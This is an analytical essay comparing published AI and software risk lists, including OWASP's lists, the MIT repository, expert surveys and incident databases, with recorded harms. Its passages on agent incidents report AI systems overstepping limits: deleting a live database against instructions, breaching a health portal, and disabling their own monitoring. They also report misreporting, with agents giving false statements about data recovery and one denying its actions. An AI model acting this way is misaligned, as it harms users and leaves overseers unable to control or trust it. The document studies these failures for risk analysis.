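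In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything. It then gave false information about whether the data could be recovered. In the same month, Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, misinterpreted instructions about files and wiped a user's folder.

OWASP chose the Replit case as its example of a rogue agent, the tenth item on its list for agents. That label describes the agent's false statements well, but the damage was possible because a coding agent could delete live data. The LLM list covers that preventable mistake under excessive agency. OWASP originally filed the Gemini case in its tracker under unexpected code execution, which seems a poor fit, since nobody had planted any code for the agent to run.

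Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, thinks OWASP's approach to excessive agency is backwards. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", arguing that an agent with too few permissions can't repair its own faults. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. That may work for mistakes that are easy to undo, but it would have done little for Replit's customer, because the data was gone before any feedback could arrive and the agent's report of what had happened was wrong.

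The agent list mainly covers attacks. In Sotiropoulos's slides, the definitions of eight of the ten items involve an attacker, manipulated input or stolen authority. Only cascading failures and rogue agents, ranked eighth and tenth, clearly allow for an agent that goes wrong on its own.

That proved a significant limit in 2026. Fortune reported in October, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of this until September, Information Age reported in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

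A few days after Fortune's report, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour. According to PointGuard AI's tracker, the agents disabled alerts and removed a monitor, and one of them denied it. ABC News reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that the agents had treated routine instructions as permission. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

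| Event | Best-fitting item on the agent list | Position | Other items, read broadly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most of OpenAI's 19 cases, May and June 2026 | Rogue agents | 10 | Tool misuse (2) |
| Medicare portal breach, June 2026 | Rogue agents | 10 | Tool misuse (2), identity and privilege abuse (3) |
| Weakened monitoring, October 2026 | Rogue agents | 10 | Tool misuse (2) |

The weakened monitoring is the list's most successful prediction. In January 2026, Sotiropoulos wrote that a rogue agent "may evade monitoring" and gave the example of an agent that hid its mistake. Nine months later, OpenAI reported almost exactly that. But the item was at the bottom of the list, and the Replit failure happened five months before OWASP published the list.

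If tool misuse includes any harmful use of a permitted tool, the same events fall under the second item and the ranking looks excellent. The Capital One breach was similarly hard to classify under OWASP's web list. The narrower definition of tool misuse seems better here, because OWASP itself classifies this kind of behaviour under rogue agents.

The Medicare breach also affected the people who ran the portal, whom the list doesn't address. OWASP writes for companies that build or use agents, which in this case means OpenAI. The portal's operators needed a portal that kept intruders out, and to them the agent was an intruder like any other.

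All of these cases come from one company, which decided what to investigate and publish. They don't give a failure rate, because the count leaves out the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without trouble. They also can't show whether other companies' agents do better or only get less public scrutiny.

The older LLM list did better at anticipating such failures. OWASP included excessive agency in August 2023, when few companies let a model do much, and 23 months before the Replit agent deleted the database. That is one of the longest lead times on any of OWASP's lists for a risk that was new at the time. The voters had almost no data, so they were forecasting. They ranked the risk eighth, and OWASP moved it up to third only in August 2026, after most of the failures that OpenAI has published.

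## General AI risk taxonomies and expert rankings, compared with recorded incidents

General AI risk lists cover a wider range of harms than OWASP's AI lists, including job losses, biased hiring and AI-designed weapons. Their main readers are governments, AI developers and researchers. Many of these lists don't rank their risks, but we can still compare the risks they mention with collections of AI incidents (reported cases of AI systems causing harm). These collections are a much rougher record than the KEV catalogue.

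### How risks get onto the lists

The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks into categories without ranking them. For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched for existing classifications of AI risk, screened almost 8,000 records and added documents that experts recommended. The March 2026 version sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into seven domains and 24 subdomains. So a risk is in the repository if someone had already included it in a broad classification written in English. Slattery and colleagues left out documents about a single type of risk or a single industry, so a subject with a large literature of its own can look neglected.

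NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, is also unranked and describes 12 risks in alphabetical order. NIST wrote it with the help of a public working group. Slattery and colleagues found all seven of their domains in it, but only 10 of their 24 subdomains.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets priorities by which risks it includes, without ranking them. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must always assess four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Their first draft also named large-scale discrimination, but the final four don't include it. More documents in the MIT repository mention unfair discrimination than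 any other risk, so the drafters weren't choosing risks by how often people raise them. They also had a legal reason to be selective, because the EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to the most capable models, and even a simple hiring tool can discriminate.

In expert rankings, the organisers choose which risks go into the questionnaire, and the respondents put them in order. A 2025 survey of AI experts used MIT's 24 subdomains, while the World Economic Forum asks its respondents about 33 global risks, only one of which covers AI in general.

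### What the documents mention and what the incidents show

The share of the repository's documents that mention a domain roughly measures how much attention that domain gets. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort incidents into the same domains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports submitted by the public and experts.

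| Domain | Documents that mention it | Share of all coded risks | Place by incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% | 2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | 19% | 7 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 16% | 1 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 14% | 3 to 6 |
| Privacy and security | 67% | 13% | 3 to 6 |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | 7% | 3 to 6 |
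| Misinformation | 47% | 5% | 3 to 6 |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative names the domains in first and second place. Socioeconomic and environmental incidents are placed last based on an earlier version of its *AI Incident Tracker*, which described them as very rare compared with those in the other domains, with no more than three in any year.

We know the places of three of the seven domains, which limits the Spearman correlation between attention and incidents to between 0.04 and 0.39, depending on the order of the other four. A random order of seven items would give a correlation of at least 0.39 about one time in five, so attention is weak evidence of which domains have the most incidents.

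Most of the mismatch comes from socioeconomic and environmental harm, which ranks second in attention and last in incidents. Without it, the correlation would be between 0.37 and 0.94. But the comparison is unfair to this domain, partly because it has six subdomains and misinformation has only two, so a document has more chances to mention it. Some of its subdomains, such as governance failure and competition between AI developers, are also conditions that make harm more likely, not events that someone would report as incidents.

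### Fraud

Fraud, by contrast, gets less attention than its share of recorded incidents would suggest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of incidents in the largest domain, malicious actors. Only 37% of the documents mention this subdomain, which puts it joint tenth of 24. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) points to a similar gap in the notes that developers publish with their models. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) summarises the catalog as showing that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation compared with how often they appear in recorded incidents.

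The gap has narrowed. In the coding by Slattery and colleagues, fraud appears in 11 of the 41 usable documents dated 2023 or earlier (27%) and in 16 of the 31 later ones (52%). Later documents cover more subdomains in general, 9.9 on average compared with 7.3, but that accounts for less than half of the increase. Fraud's share of incidents in the tracker rose every year from 2021 to 2025, so most authors seem to have added fraud once it was common, much as OWASP's early web lists followed attacks. A few documents included it earlier, among them a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

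### How the choice of database changes the order

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger collection, built by automatically searching hundreds of millions of news articles. Its 54,386 incidents are also sorted by MIT's categories. The table gives the six most common subdomains.

| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Share in RiskNet | MIT tracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
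| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 19.8% | Most of the second-largest domain |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 18.2% | Very few cyberattacks |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | 11.8% | Most of the largest domain |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 11.1% | – |
| Attacks on AI systems' own security flaws | 34% | 9.1% | – |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 5.9% | – |

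RiskNet and the tracker differ most clearly on cyberattacks and weapons, which rank second in RiskNet but are rare in the tracker. The two collections have very different sources. About two thirds of the reports behind RiskNet's incidents come from a commercial collection of negative AI news from China, and most of the rest come from an English-language web archive. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit stories. RiskNet's category also includes the use of weapons, so it may contain war reporting that nobody would think to submit to the AI Incident Database.

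Some of the difference may be classification error. Zhang and colleagues tested the model that assigned RiskNet's subdomains against labels checked by experts, and it scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. At that level of accuracy, the order of fraud and false information is unreliable, because they are less than a percentage point apart.

We also can't tell from RiskNet whether attention matches incidents, because we know only its top six subdomains. The correlation across all 24 could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.89, depending on the order of the other 18. Unfair discrimination is one clear mismatch, since more documents mention it than any other subdomain (63%) but it isn't in RiskNet's top six.

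Allmendinger and colleagues built a third collection by combining the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and a news monitor run by the OECD. After merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents since 2016. They then studied the 1,901 that involved companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. System failures, meaning errors, unreliable behaviour and security flaws, made up 42% of these. Fraud, cyberattacks and weapons together made up at most 13%, compared with 30% in RiskNet, largely because most scammers don't work for listed companies and five such companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents studied.

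The three databases also define an incident differently, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out. AIAAIC puts more emphasis on job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). In September 2024 it listed 1,009 incidents and a further 411 "issues". Because of this difference in emphasis, a tracker built on AIAAIC would probably have more entries in the socioeconomic domain, even if the underlying harms were the same.

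### Why incident counts mislead

In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, says that the press covers only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. He thinks the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The press is also more likely to cover a celebrity deepfake than a benefits office wrongly rejecting a single claim.

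Many outlets also report the same story, so anyone counting incidents has to decide which reports belong together. RiskNet's incidents come from 264,776 reports, and the largest incident has 151 reports. Zhang and colleagues tried a looser rule for merging reports, but it put more than 260,000 of them into a single incident. The strict rule they chose sometimes splits one incident into several, and in a test it turned 351 known incidents into 476. If it splits incidents at the same rate everywhere, the true total is nearer 40,000 than the 54,386 it counted.

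Even without duplicates, one incident can be thousands of times larger than another. By one estimate that Booth cites, the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early 2026. The AI Incident Database treats an ongoing episode as one incident, so all of these images could count the same as one chatbot insulting a student. Severity ratings would help, but they are unreliable so far. In spot checks, Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, found that about 20% of the tracker's incidents may have severity ratings that differ from a human's by one or two points.

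Nobody knows how often people use each kind of AI system, so the counts can't be turned into rates. If chatbot incidents double while chatbot use grows tenfold, the risk per use falls by 80%, but a chart of incidents shows only the doubling. Comparisons between domains have the same problem. Robustness failures may be common in the databases because AI systems are unreliable, or because people use them billions of times a day.

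Some harms rarely appear as separate events. Mylius told Booth that privacy problems, the erosion of rights and misinformation are less obvious in any one incident, but "add up to quite significant harms overall". Allmendinger and colleagues give a rare recorded example, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. The sites could see the drop in their own traffic figures, but a worker who never gets an interview because of a hiring algorithm has no comparable data.

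Other harms stay secret because the company involved doesn't disclose them. In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report incidents, but only the most serious ones, and to the authorities rather than the public.

### Did companies name the risks first?

Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks in annual filings. Because these risk lists are dated, Allmendinger and colleagues could check whether a company had named a type of risk before an incident of that type. They sorted both the risks and the incidents into MIT's subdomains, using language models for most of the classification.

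In 45% of the 1,901 cases, the company had named the risk beforehand. The rate was 62% for system failures and 1% for harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. A company that names many risks will match many incidents by chance, so Allmendinger and colleagues also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. The rate after shuffling was 54% for system failures and 29% for harms to society. The companies therefore did only a little better than chance on system failures and far worse than chance on harms to society.

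This fits the purpose of the filings. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would want to know, and a crash involving a Tesla can cost Tesla money in a way that a weaker press in Turkey doesn't cost Google money. Tesla had named the risk in advance in 93% of its cases, and Meta in 41%.

Coverage has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type the company had not named beforehand and did not name in its next filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies began to name many more AI risks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and longer lists cover more, as do broader categories on OWASP's list. The test is also lenient, because almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which would have given readers little idea of what was about to go wrong.

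### The 2025 expert ranking

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate MIT's 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which the same people answer several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming organisations and governments add no further safeguards.

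| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | 95% interval | Documents in the MIT repository that mention it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 26% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe releases because of an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 21% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 60% |
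| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 41% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 37% |

The order of these five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The fact that relatively few documents mention the top two risks in the table is more informative. Only two of the five, false information and the combined category of cyberattacks and weapons, are among the six most common subdomains in RiskNet. This doesn't necessarily mean the experts were wrong, because they were judging how bad the harm could be, and an incident count provides almost no evidence about rare catastrophes.

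The results depended on who answered and what they were asked. Only specialists rated severity, with 34 to 163 people rating each risk. All the experts then chose their three biggest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among these concerns but 20th by severity. Cyberattacks and weapons were the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have received if the choices were random. The experts therefore agreed much less about priorities than a ranked table suggests.

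On severity, the panel disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is, especially for risks with no past cases to go by, such as misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's) and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35%, though at least one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. The panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general, because some members nominated themselves and only 20% of those invited through channels that Saeri and colleagues could track completed the survey. Most of the panel (79%) came from Europe or North America.

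Unlike OWASP's lists, this ranking comes with probabilities and a deadline, so people can check it. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the other six more than 5%. The expected number of risks that lead to catastrophe by late 2030 is at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because several might happen together or none might happen. This would not change the expected number, but one disaster could count under several risks.

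Checking these forecasts won't be simple. The threshold of $100 billion in damage is far easier to reach than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. The definition also includes harms such as "global democratic collapse", and people will disagree about whether these have occurred. If governments introduce safeguards, these forecasts no longer apply. The experts gave a second set for that case, in which five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%.

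### The Global Risks Report and the pandemic

The World Economic Forum has published its Global Risks Report since 2006, long enough to compare its rankings with what happened. The 2020 edition, published on 15 January 2020, was based on a survey from the previous autumn. According to Wikipedia's *Global Risks Report* article, the five risks ranked most likely were all environmental. Infectious disease ranked tenth by impact and wasn't in the top ten by likelihood. Eight weeks after the report came out, the World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic.

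The ranking of infectious disease seems to have followed the news. It was second by impact in the 2015 edition, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, then fell as the epidemic receded. In the 2021 edition, it was first by impact and fourth by likelihood. The 2020 report covered this risk better in its text than in its ranking. A chapter on health systems warned that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic.

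As with low EPSS scores, a low rating for a rare event can be right even if the event then happens, so one pandemic doesn't show that the respondents misjudged its likelihood. A fair test needs many risks and many years. *Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases* compared the likelihood ratings in the 2006 to 2024 editions with historical shocks and found consistent mismatches in most categories of risk. It also found that the text of the reports overemphasised economic concerns compared with the survey answers. The World Economic Forum says the report doesn't offer predictions, which is much the same defence as OWASP's.

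The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" eighth among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, though only 4% of respondents chose it. By severity, AI ranks 30th of 33 over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two periods. Respondents could pick only one risk for the 2026 crisis ranking, so a small, worried minority can put AI in the top ten, while the severity rankings average everyone's scores.

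AI's low rank in the two-year outlook also depends on how the Forum divides up the risks. The Forum lists misinformation and disinformation (second) and cyber insecurity (sixth) separately from AI. AI contributes to both, so a respondent who worries about deepfakes in elections or automated hacking may not have scored AI itself highly.

The short-term ranking can shift with people's attention. Most environmental risks fell in the 2026 edition's two-year ranking, while extreme weather, biodiversity loss and changes to the Earth's systems still held the top three places in the ten-year ranking, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). The danger from extreme weather over the next two years probably hadn't dropped, so it is more likely that respondents were thinking about trade conflicts and wars.

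The Forum's respondents and the AI experts in the Delphi study gave their views within a few months of each other. The AI experts gave most of the risks in their field at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, while the Forum's respondents ranked AI near the bottom for the next two years. Both results could be right, because the periods differ and the Forum's respondents were comparing AI with wars and recessions. But a government asking how urgent AI risk is would get very different answers from the two groups.

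## How ranked lists change what people test, fix and study

A ranked list can change the data that people later use to check it. If a list leads companies to test for certain weaknesses and fix them, those weaknesses may show up more often in test results and less often in attacks, whether or not the list ranked them correctly.

### How the Top 10 became a requirement

OWASP meant the Top 10 to raise awareness, but the 2017 edition calls it "the de facto application security standard". The 2010 edition names the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, among those that refer to the list. The FTC's advice is fairly general. In its *Start with Security* slides, for example, it tells businesses to train their engineers in secure coding and test for common vulnerabilities.

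PCI DSS has more force because companies that handle card payments have to follow it. Version 3.2.1 had ten numbered items on common coding flaws. It also required companies to follow current best practice, and gave an OWASP guide and the CWE Top 25 as examples, according to Cloudaware's *6.5 Address common coding vulnerabilities in software-development processes*. Version 4.0 merged the ten items into one more generally worded requirement, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) explains.

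The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), version 4.0.1, has its own list of attacks that developers must guard against. The list includes injection, cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery, and attacks on memory buffers, weak cryptography and access control, plus any other flaw their company has ranked as high-risk. Penetration testers, who attack a company's systems with its permission, must look for at least these flaws. Developers must also train in secure coding every year.

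SC Media reports that version 4.0 of PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, cites the OWASP Top 10 several times as a reference model. But the requirements on secure coding and penetration testing in version 4.0.1 don't name the list, and the accompanying guidance refers to other OWASP documents, such as its code review guide. The standard also goes beyond the Top 10 in places. Since 31 March 2025, it has required an automated tool that detects and blocks attacks on public web applications, which is close to what OWASP's rejected 2017 draft of the list asked for.

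Some rules adopt an OWASP list more directly. A secure coding template from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority requires critical systems to have defences against OWASP's top ten risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate.

Tools spread the list further. TechBeacon (2017) reports that vulnerability scanners and bug bounty sites, which pay outsiders to report flaws, sort their findings by the Top 10. Synopsys advertises that its code scanner links each finding to the list, making compliance reports easy to produce.

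Compliance requirements can also make developers study problems that their tools have already eliminated. In Contrast Security's *Behind-the-Scenes Observations on the 2021 OWASP Top Ten* (2021), Brian Glas, one of the list's leaders, writes that some programming languages and frameworks had eliminated whole categories of vulnerability listed in the 2017 edition. Trainers still had to teach all ten categories for compliance, so some developers sat through material mostly irrelevant to their work.

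A reviewer who relies on the list can miss other requirements too. NetSPI's *Performing Code Reviews to PCI Requirements* compared the 2010 edition with the card industry's rules and found that the edition omitted the requirement to delete magnetic-stripe data after a payment goes through.

Andrew van der Stock, who leads the project, told IBM that "it doesn't really matter what order it is; just do it". If companies follow that advice, the difference between tenth and eleventh place will affect their behaviour more than the difference between first and fifth.

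### How a list could confirm itself

The OWASP list may reinforce itself. When OWASP lists a weakness, customers may ask for tests that find it, and vendors may improve those tests and run them on more applications. The results would then go back to OWASP and support keeping the weakness on the list. Glas says that 12 of the 13 organisations that supplied data for the 2021 edition were application security companies, so firms that sell tests also supply evidence for the list.

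Suppose a testing company examines 10,000 applications, of which 400 contain weakness A and another 400 contain weakness B. A is on the list, so the company tests 90% of the applications for it, using a mature tool that finds three quarters of the cases. It tests only 30% for B, using a new tool that finds half. It will report A in 270 applications and B in 60, so A will look 4.5 times as common as B even though they are equally common.

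MasterCard's early rules for scanning companies show how ease of testing can narrow a list. Scanners varied in how well they could find application flaws without intrusive tests. According to SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS*, MasterCard responded by requiring scanning companies to detect only two weaknesses from the OWASP list, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. A company whose scans met that rule could still have most of the other problems on the list.

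Testing tools can also influence the lists. OWASP added XML external entities to its list in 2017 mainly because of data from tools that analyse source code. The flaw may therefore have joined the list without becoming more common, because those tools had become better at finding it.

### What changed when OWASP opened its data call

For the 2017 edition, OWASP asked contributors about a fixed set of weakness types, which Glas puts at 35, and gave them a field for anything else. Contributors rarely used that field, according to *A00:2021*. For the 2021 edition, OWASP asked for data on any weakness and received data on almost 400 types. Broken access control, which lets users see or do things they shouldn't, rose from fifth place to first.

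Contributors reported few extra weaknesses in 2017, which is good evidence that they mostly report what OWASP asks about. This supports the whole loop only if OWASP took the 35 types largely from earlier lists. That seems likely, but the rise of access control doesn't establish it, because OWASP changed several other things at the same time.

| | 2017 edition | 2021 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakness types in the data | About 35 | Almost 400 |
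| Applications | About 114,000 | Over 500,000 |
| Sources of data | More than 40 submissions | 13 organisations |
| Scores for exploitability and impact | Team's judgement | CVSS averages |
| Ease of detection | Part of the score | Not scored |
| Rank of broken access control | 5 | 1 |

Under OWASP's old formula, better prevalence data alone couldn't have put access control first, so OWASP had to change the scoring or its other judgements. In 2017, it rated access control 2 out of 3 for each of exploitability, prevalence and detectability, and 3 for impact, giving a score of (2 + 2 + 2)/3 × 3 = 6. Injection scored (3 + 2 + 3)/3 × 3 = 8. Raising access control's prevalence rating to the maximum would have increased its score only to 7. If the new data had also lowered injection's prevalence rating to the minimum, the two would have tied at 7.

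OWASP also broadened the broken access control category, which covered 34 weakness types in 2021, including path traversal, according to Black Kite's *The OWASP Top 10 2021 Highlights Changes in Cybersecurity*. Injection covered 33 types, so breadth doesn't explain access control's lead over it. OWASP counted about 318,000 occurrences of access control weaknesses and 274,000 of injection.

Access control weaknesses affected 3.81% of tested applications on average, while misconfiguration affected 4.5%, so access control wasn't the most prevalent category by every measure. It may also have become a bigger problem as more applications made their functions available through APIs, which would have raised its rank even with the old data call.

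The 2025 edition makes it less likely that an unusual set of contributors caused the result. OWASP again accepted data on any weakness, received data on 589 types, and ranked access control first. Only three of the 12 contributors named in 2021 (Contrast Security, Probely and Veracode) were named again in 2025. But OWASP kept the CVSS-based scoring and the broad categories, so those may still have caused the result.

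The open data call probably gave OWASP a fuller picture of which flaws exist, but it is unclear how much it contributed to access control's rise in the ranking. OWASP could find out by rescoring the 2021 data with only the 35 original flaw types, then with all of them, using the same formula and categories both times.

### Did the warning about request forgery work?

If developers act on a warning, they may prevent the harm and so make the warning look mistaken. Cross-site request forgery might be an example. OWASP dropped it in 2017, ten years after first listing it, because many frameworks had built-in defences and testers had found it in only 5% of applications.

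Sites usually defend against this attack by putting a secret value in each form and rejecting any request without it. A malicious page can make the visitor's browser send a request but can't read the secret. When a framework adds this value automatically, sites are protected even if their developers have never heard of the attack. Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework, added such a defence in December 2007, some months after OWASP first listed the weakness. The timing suggests the listing may have prompted the change, but researchers had been discussing the attack since at least 2001, so the Rails developers might have added the defence anyway.

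The 5% figure isn't evidence that the problem had shrunk, because there is no comparable figure from 2007. It isn't especially low either. OWASP dropped unvalidated redirects, which can send visitors to a malicious site, from the same edition even though testers had found them in about 8% of applications.

The best way to tell a successful warning from a wrong one is to look at the applications that never got the defence. Attackers should have exploited these often if the warning was right, and rarely if OWASP overrated the risk. The evidence suggests that OWASP overrated request forgery. Consultants regularly found the flaw in their clients' applications around 2007, yet it accounted for very few of the incidents in the Web Hacking Incident Database and none of the exploited vulnerabilities in MITRE's recent counts. Some attacks probably went undetected, but there would have to have been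 far more attacks than were recorded to justify OWASP ranking the flaw fifth in 2007 and 2010.

Frameworks probably made the flaw rarer, and attackers probably never had much use for it. OWASP's influence on the frameworks is the hardest part to establish, because that would take evidence of why their developers added the defence, such as design notes that cite the list.

The weakness also continued to affect what people test after it lost its own place on OWASP's list. OWASP put it back in 2021 as a type of broken access control, and it is still listed in PCI DSS, so penetration testers working to that standard must keep looking for it.

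### Has listing a weakness made it rarer?

No published study seems to show that adding a weakness to the OWASP list reduced its prevalence. OWASP credits the wider use of standard frameworks for a decline in authentication failures. NVISO similarly says that developers using modern frameworks almost have to make an extra effort to introduce SQL injection or cross-site scripting. Both explanations are plausible, but neither separates the effect of the list from everything else that made frameworks safer.

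OWASP's figures don't show an effect either. Between the 2021 and 2025 editions, the average share of applications with access control weaknesses went from 3.81% to 3.73%, although the category ranked first in both. The figure for misconfiguration fell from 4.5% to 3.00%, yet OWASP says misconfiguration became more prevalent and moved it from fifth to second. The contributors and the weaknesses in each category changed between editions, so these averages are a poor measure of change in either direction.

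MITRE's list has a similar problem. MITRE's *2025 Key Insights* (2025) warns that most of the weaknesses that fell in the ranking that year may have done so because of a change in labelling. It names two exceptions, integer overflow (a number growing too large for the space set aside for it) and server-side request forgery. OWASP may deserve credit for the fall of the second, which it added to its web list in 2021. But cloud companies also introduced defences after the 2019 Capital One breach, and attackers still exploit the weakness.

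A better study would test the same applications in the same way for several years and compare newly listed weaknesses with ones that narrowly missed the list. If the listed weaknesses declined faster than the others after publication but not before, the list would be a likely cause. Testing companies such as Veracode, which contributed to both recent editions, may already have suitable data.

### AI tests built from published lists

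AI researchers have built tests directly from lists and policies. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws 314 risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and uses 5,694 prompts to test whether models refuse harmful requests in those categories. The benchmark makes it easy to compare a model's behaviour with existing rules, but it can't reveal a risk missing from all 24 documents.

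Defences can use the same categories as tests. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes a list of AI hazards and a safety benchmark based on it. In 2024, Meta trained Llama Guard 3, a model that screens what users ask and what other models answer, on 13 of MLCommons's hazards and one more for the misuse of tools that run code. A system with this filter should do better on tests of those hazards, but the improvement is little evidence of how it handles hazards that aren't on the list.

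Security tools use OWASP's list for language models in much the same way. Promptfoo, an open-source program for testing AI applications, can generate attacks for each item on the list. Garak, a scanner maintained by the chip company Nvidia, tags many of its tests with OWASP's item numbers. A company that uses those numbers to track its progress could be comparing unrelated problems, because "LLM02" referred to insecure output handling in the 2023 edition and sensitive information disclosure in the 2025 edition.

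These examples show that lists shape how people organise AI tests, but not how many of the tests would exist without the lists. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, and researchers were publishing attacks well before OWASP ranked it number one in August 2023.

### Which AI risks get little research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. It identified 1,178 (12%) as safety and reliability papers, and compared the work of five leading AI companies with that of six US universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that appear once models are in use, such as bias, declined. The study also found gaps in research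 on medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, false statements by models, and copyright.

Lists are unlikely to be the main cause of these gaps, because several of the neglected subjects are on prominent lists. For example, NIST's generative AI profile includes false statements, misinformation and intellectual property among its 12 risks. But NIST published the profile only eight months before the end of the study's data, so any effect on research might not have shown up yet.

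Another likely cause, according to Strauss and colleagues, is that outside researchers have little access to data on how people use AI products. A university can test a model for harmful answers through its public interface, but it can't easily find out whether a chatbot makes users dependent on it over six months. Companies have that data, but they also have commercial reasons not to publish findings about addictive features or copyright.

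Test data is also uneven in language and source. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models and found a clear shortage of non-English datasets and of prompts from real use. A list of harms wouldn't reveal either gap, since a benchmark can cover every category using only invented English prompts. The review also found that developers used only a small fraction of the available datasets when they released models. If most developers choose the same few, the categories in those datasets will have an outsized influence on what gets tested.

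*The AI Model Risk Catalog* found that fraud may be neglected too. That study and the one by Strauss and colleagues measure how attention is distributed, but neither tests whether a list changed it.

OWASP's first list for language models, published in August 2023, could be used to test whether listing a threat draws attention to it. Contributors chose the ten items by vote. If the voting records survive, researchers could compare the threats that narrowly made the list with those that narrowly missed it, counting the papers, benchmarks and tool features devoted to each before and after publication. Voters should have considered the two groups about equally serious, so a gap that opened only after publication would be good evidence that being listed caused it.

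## Which lessons from software lists carry over to AI risks

The argument from software lists to AI risk lists has four premises:

1. Software lists named most of the weaknesses that attackers exploited, but put them in a poor order and often added new ones late.
2. They did so because their publishers ranked weaknesses by reports, test results and votes, not by attacks.
3. Publishers make AI risk lists in much the same way.
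4. Past cases are as good a guide to future harm from AI as they are to future attacks on software.

We conclude that AI risk lists will also cover the risks well but rank them poorly and give little advance warning. Publishers should rank AI risks by recorded harm instead.

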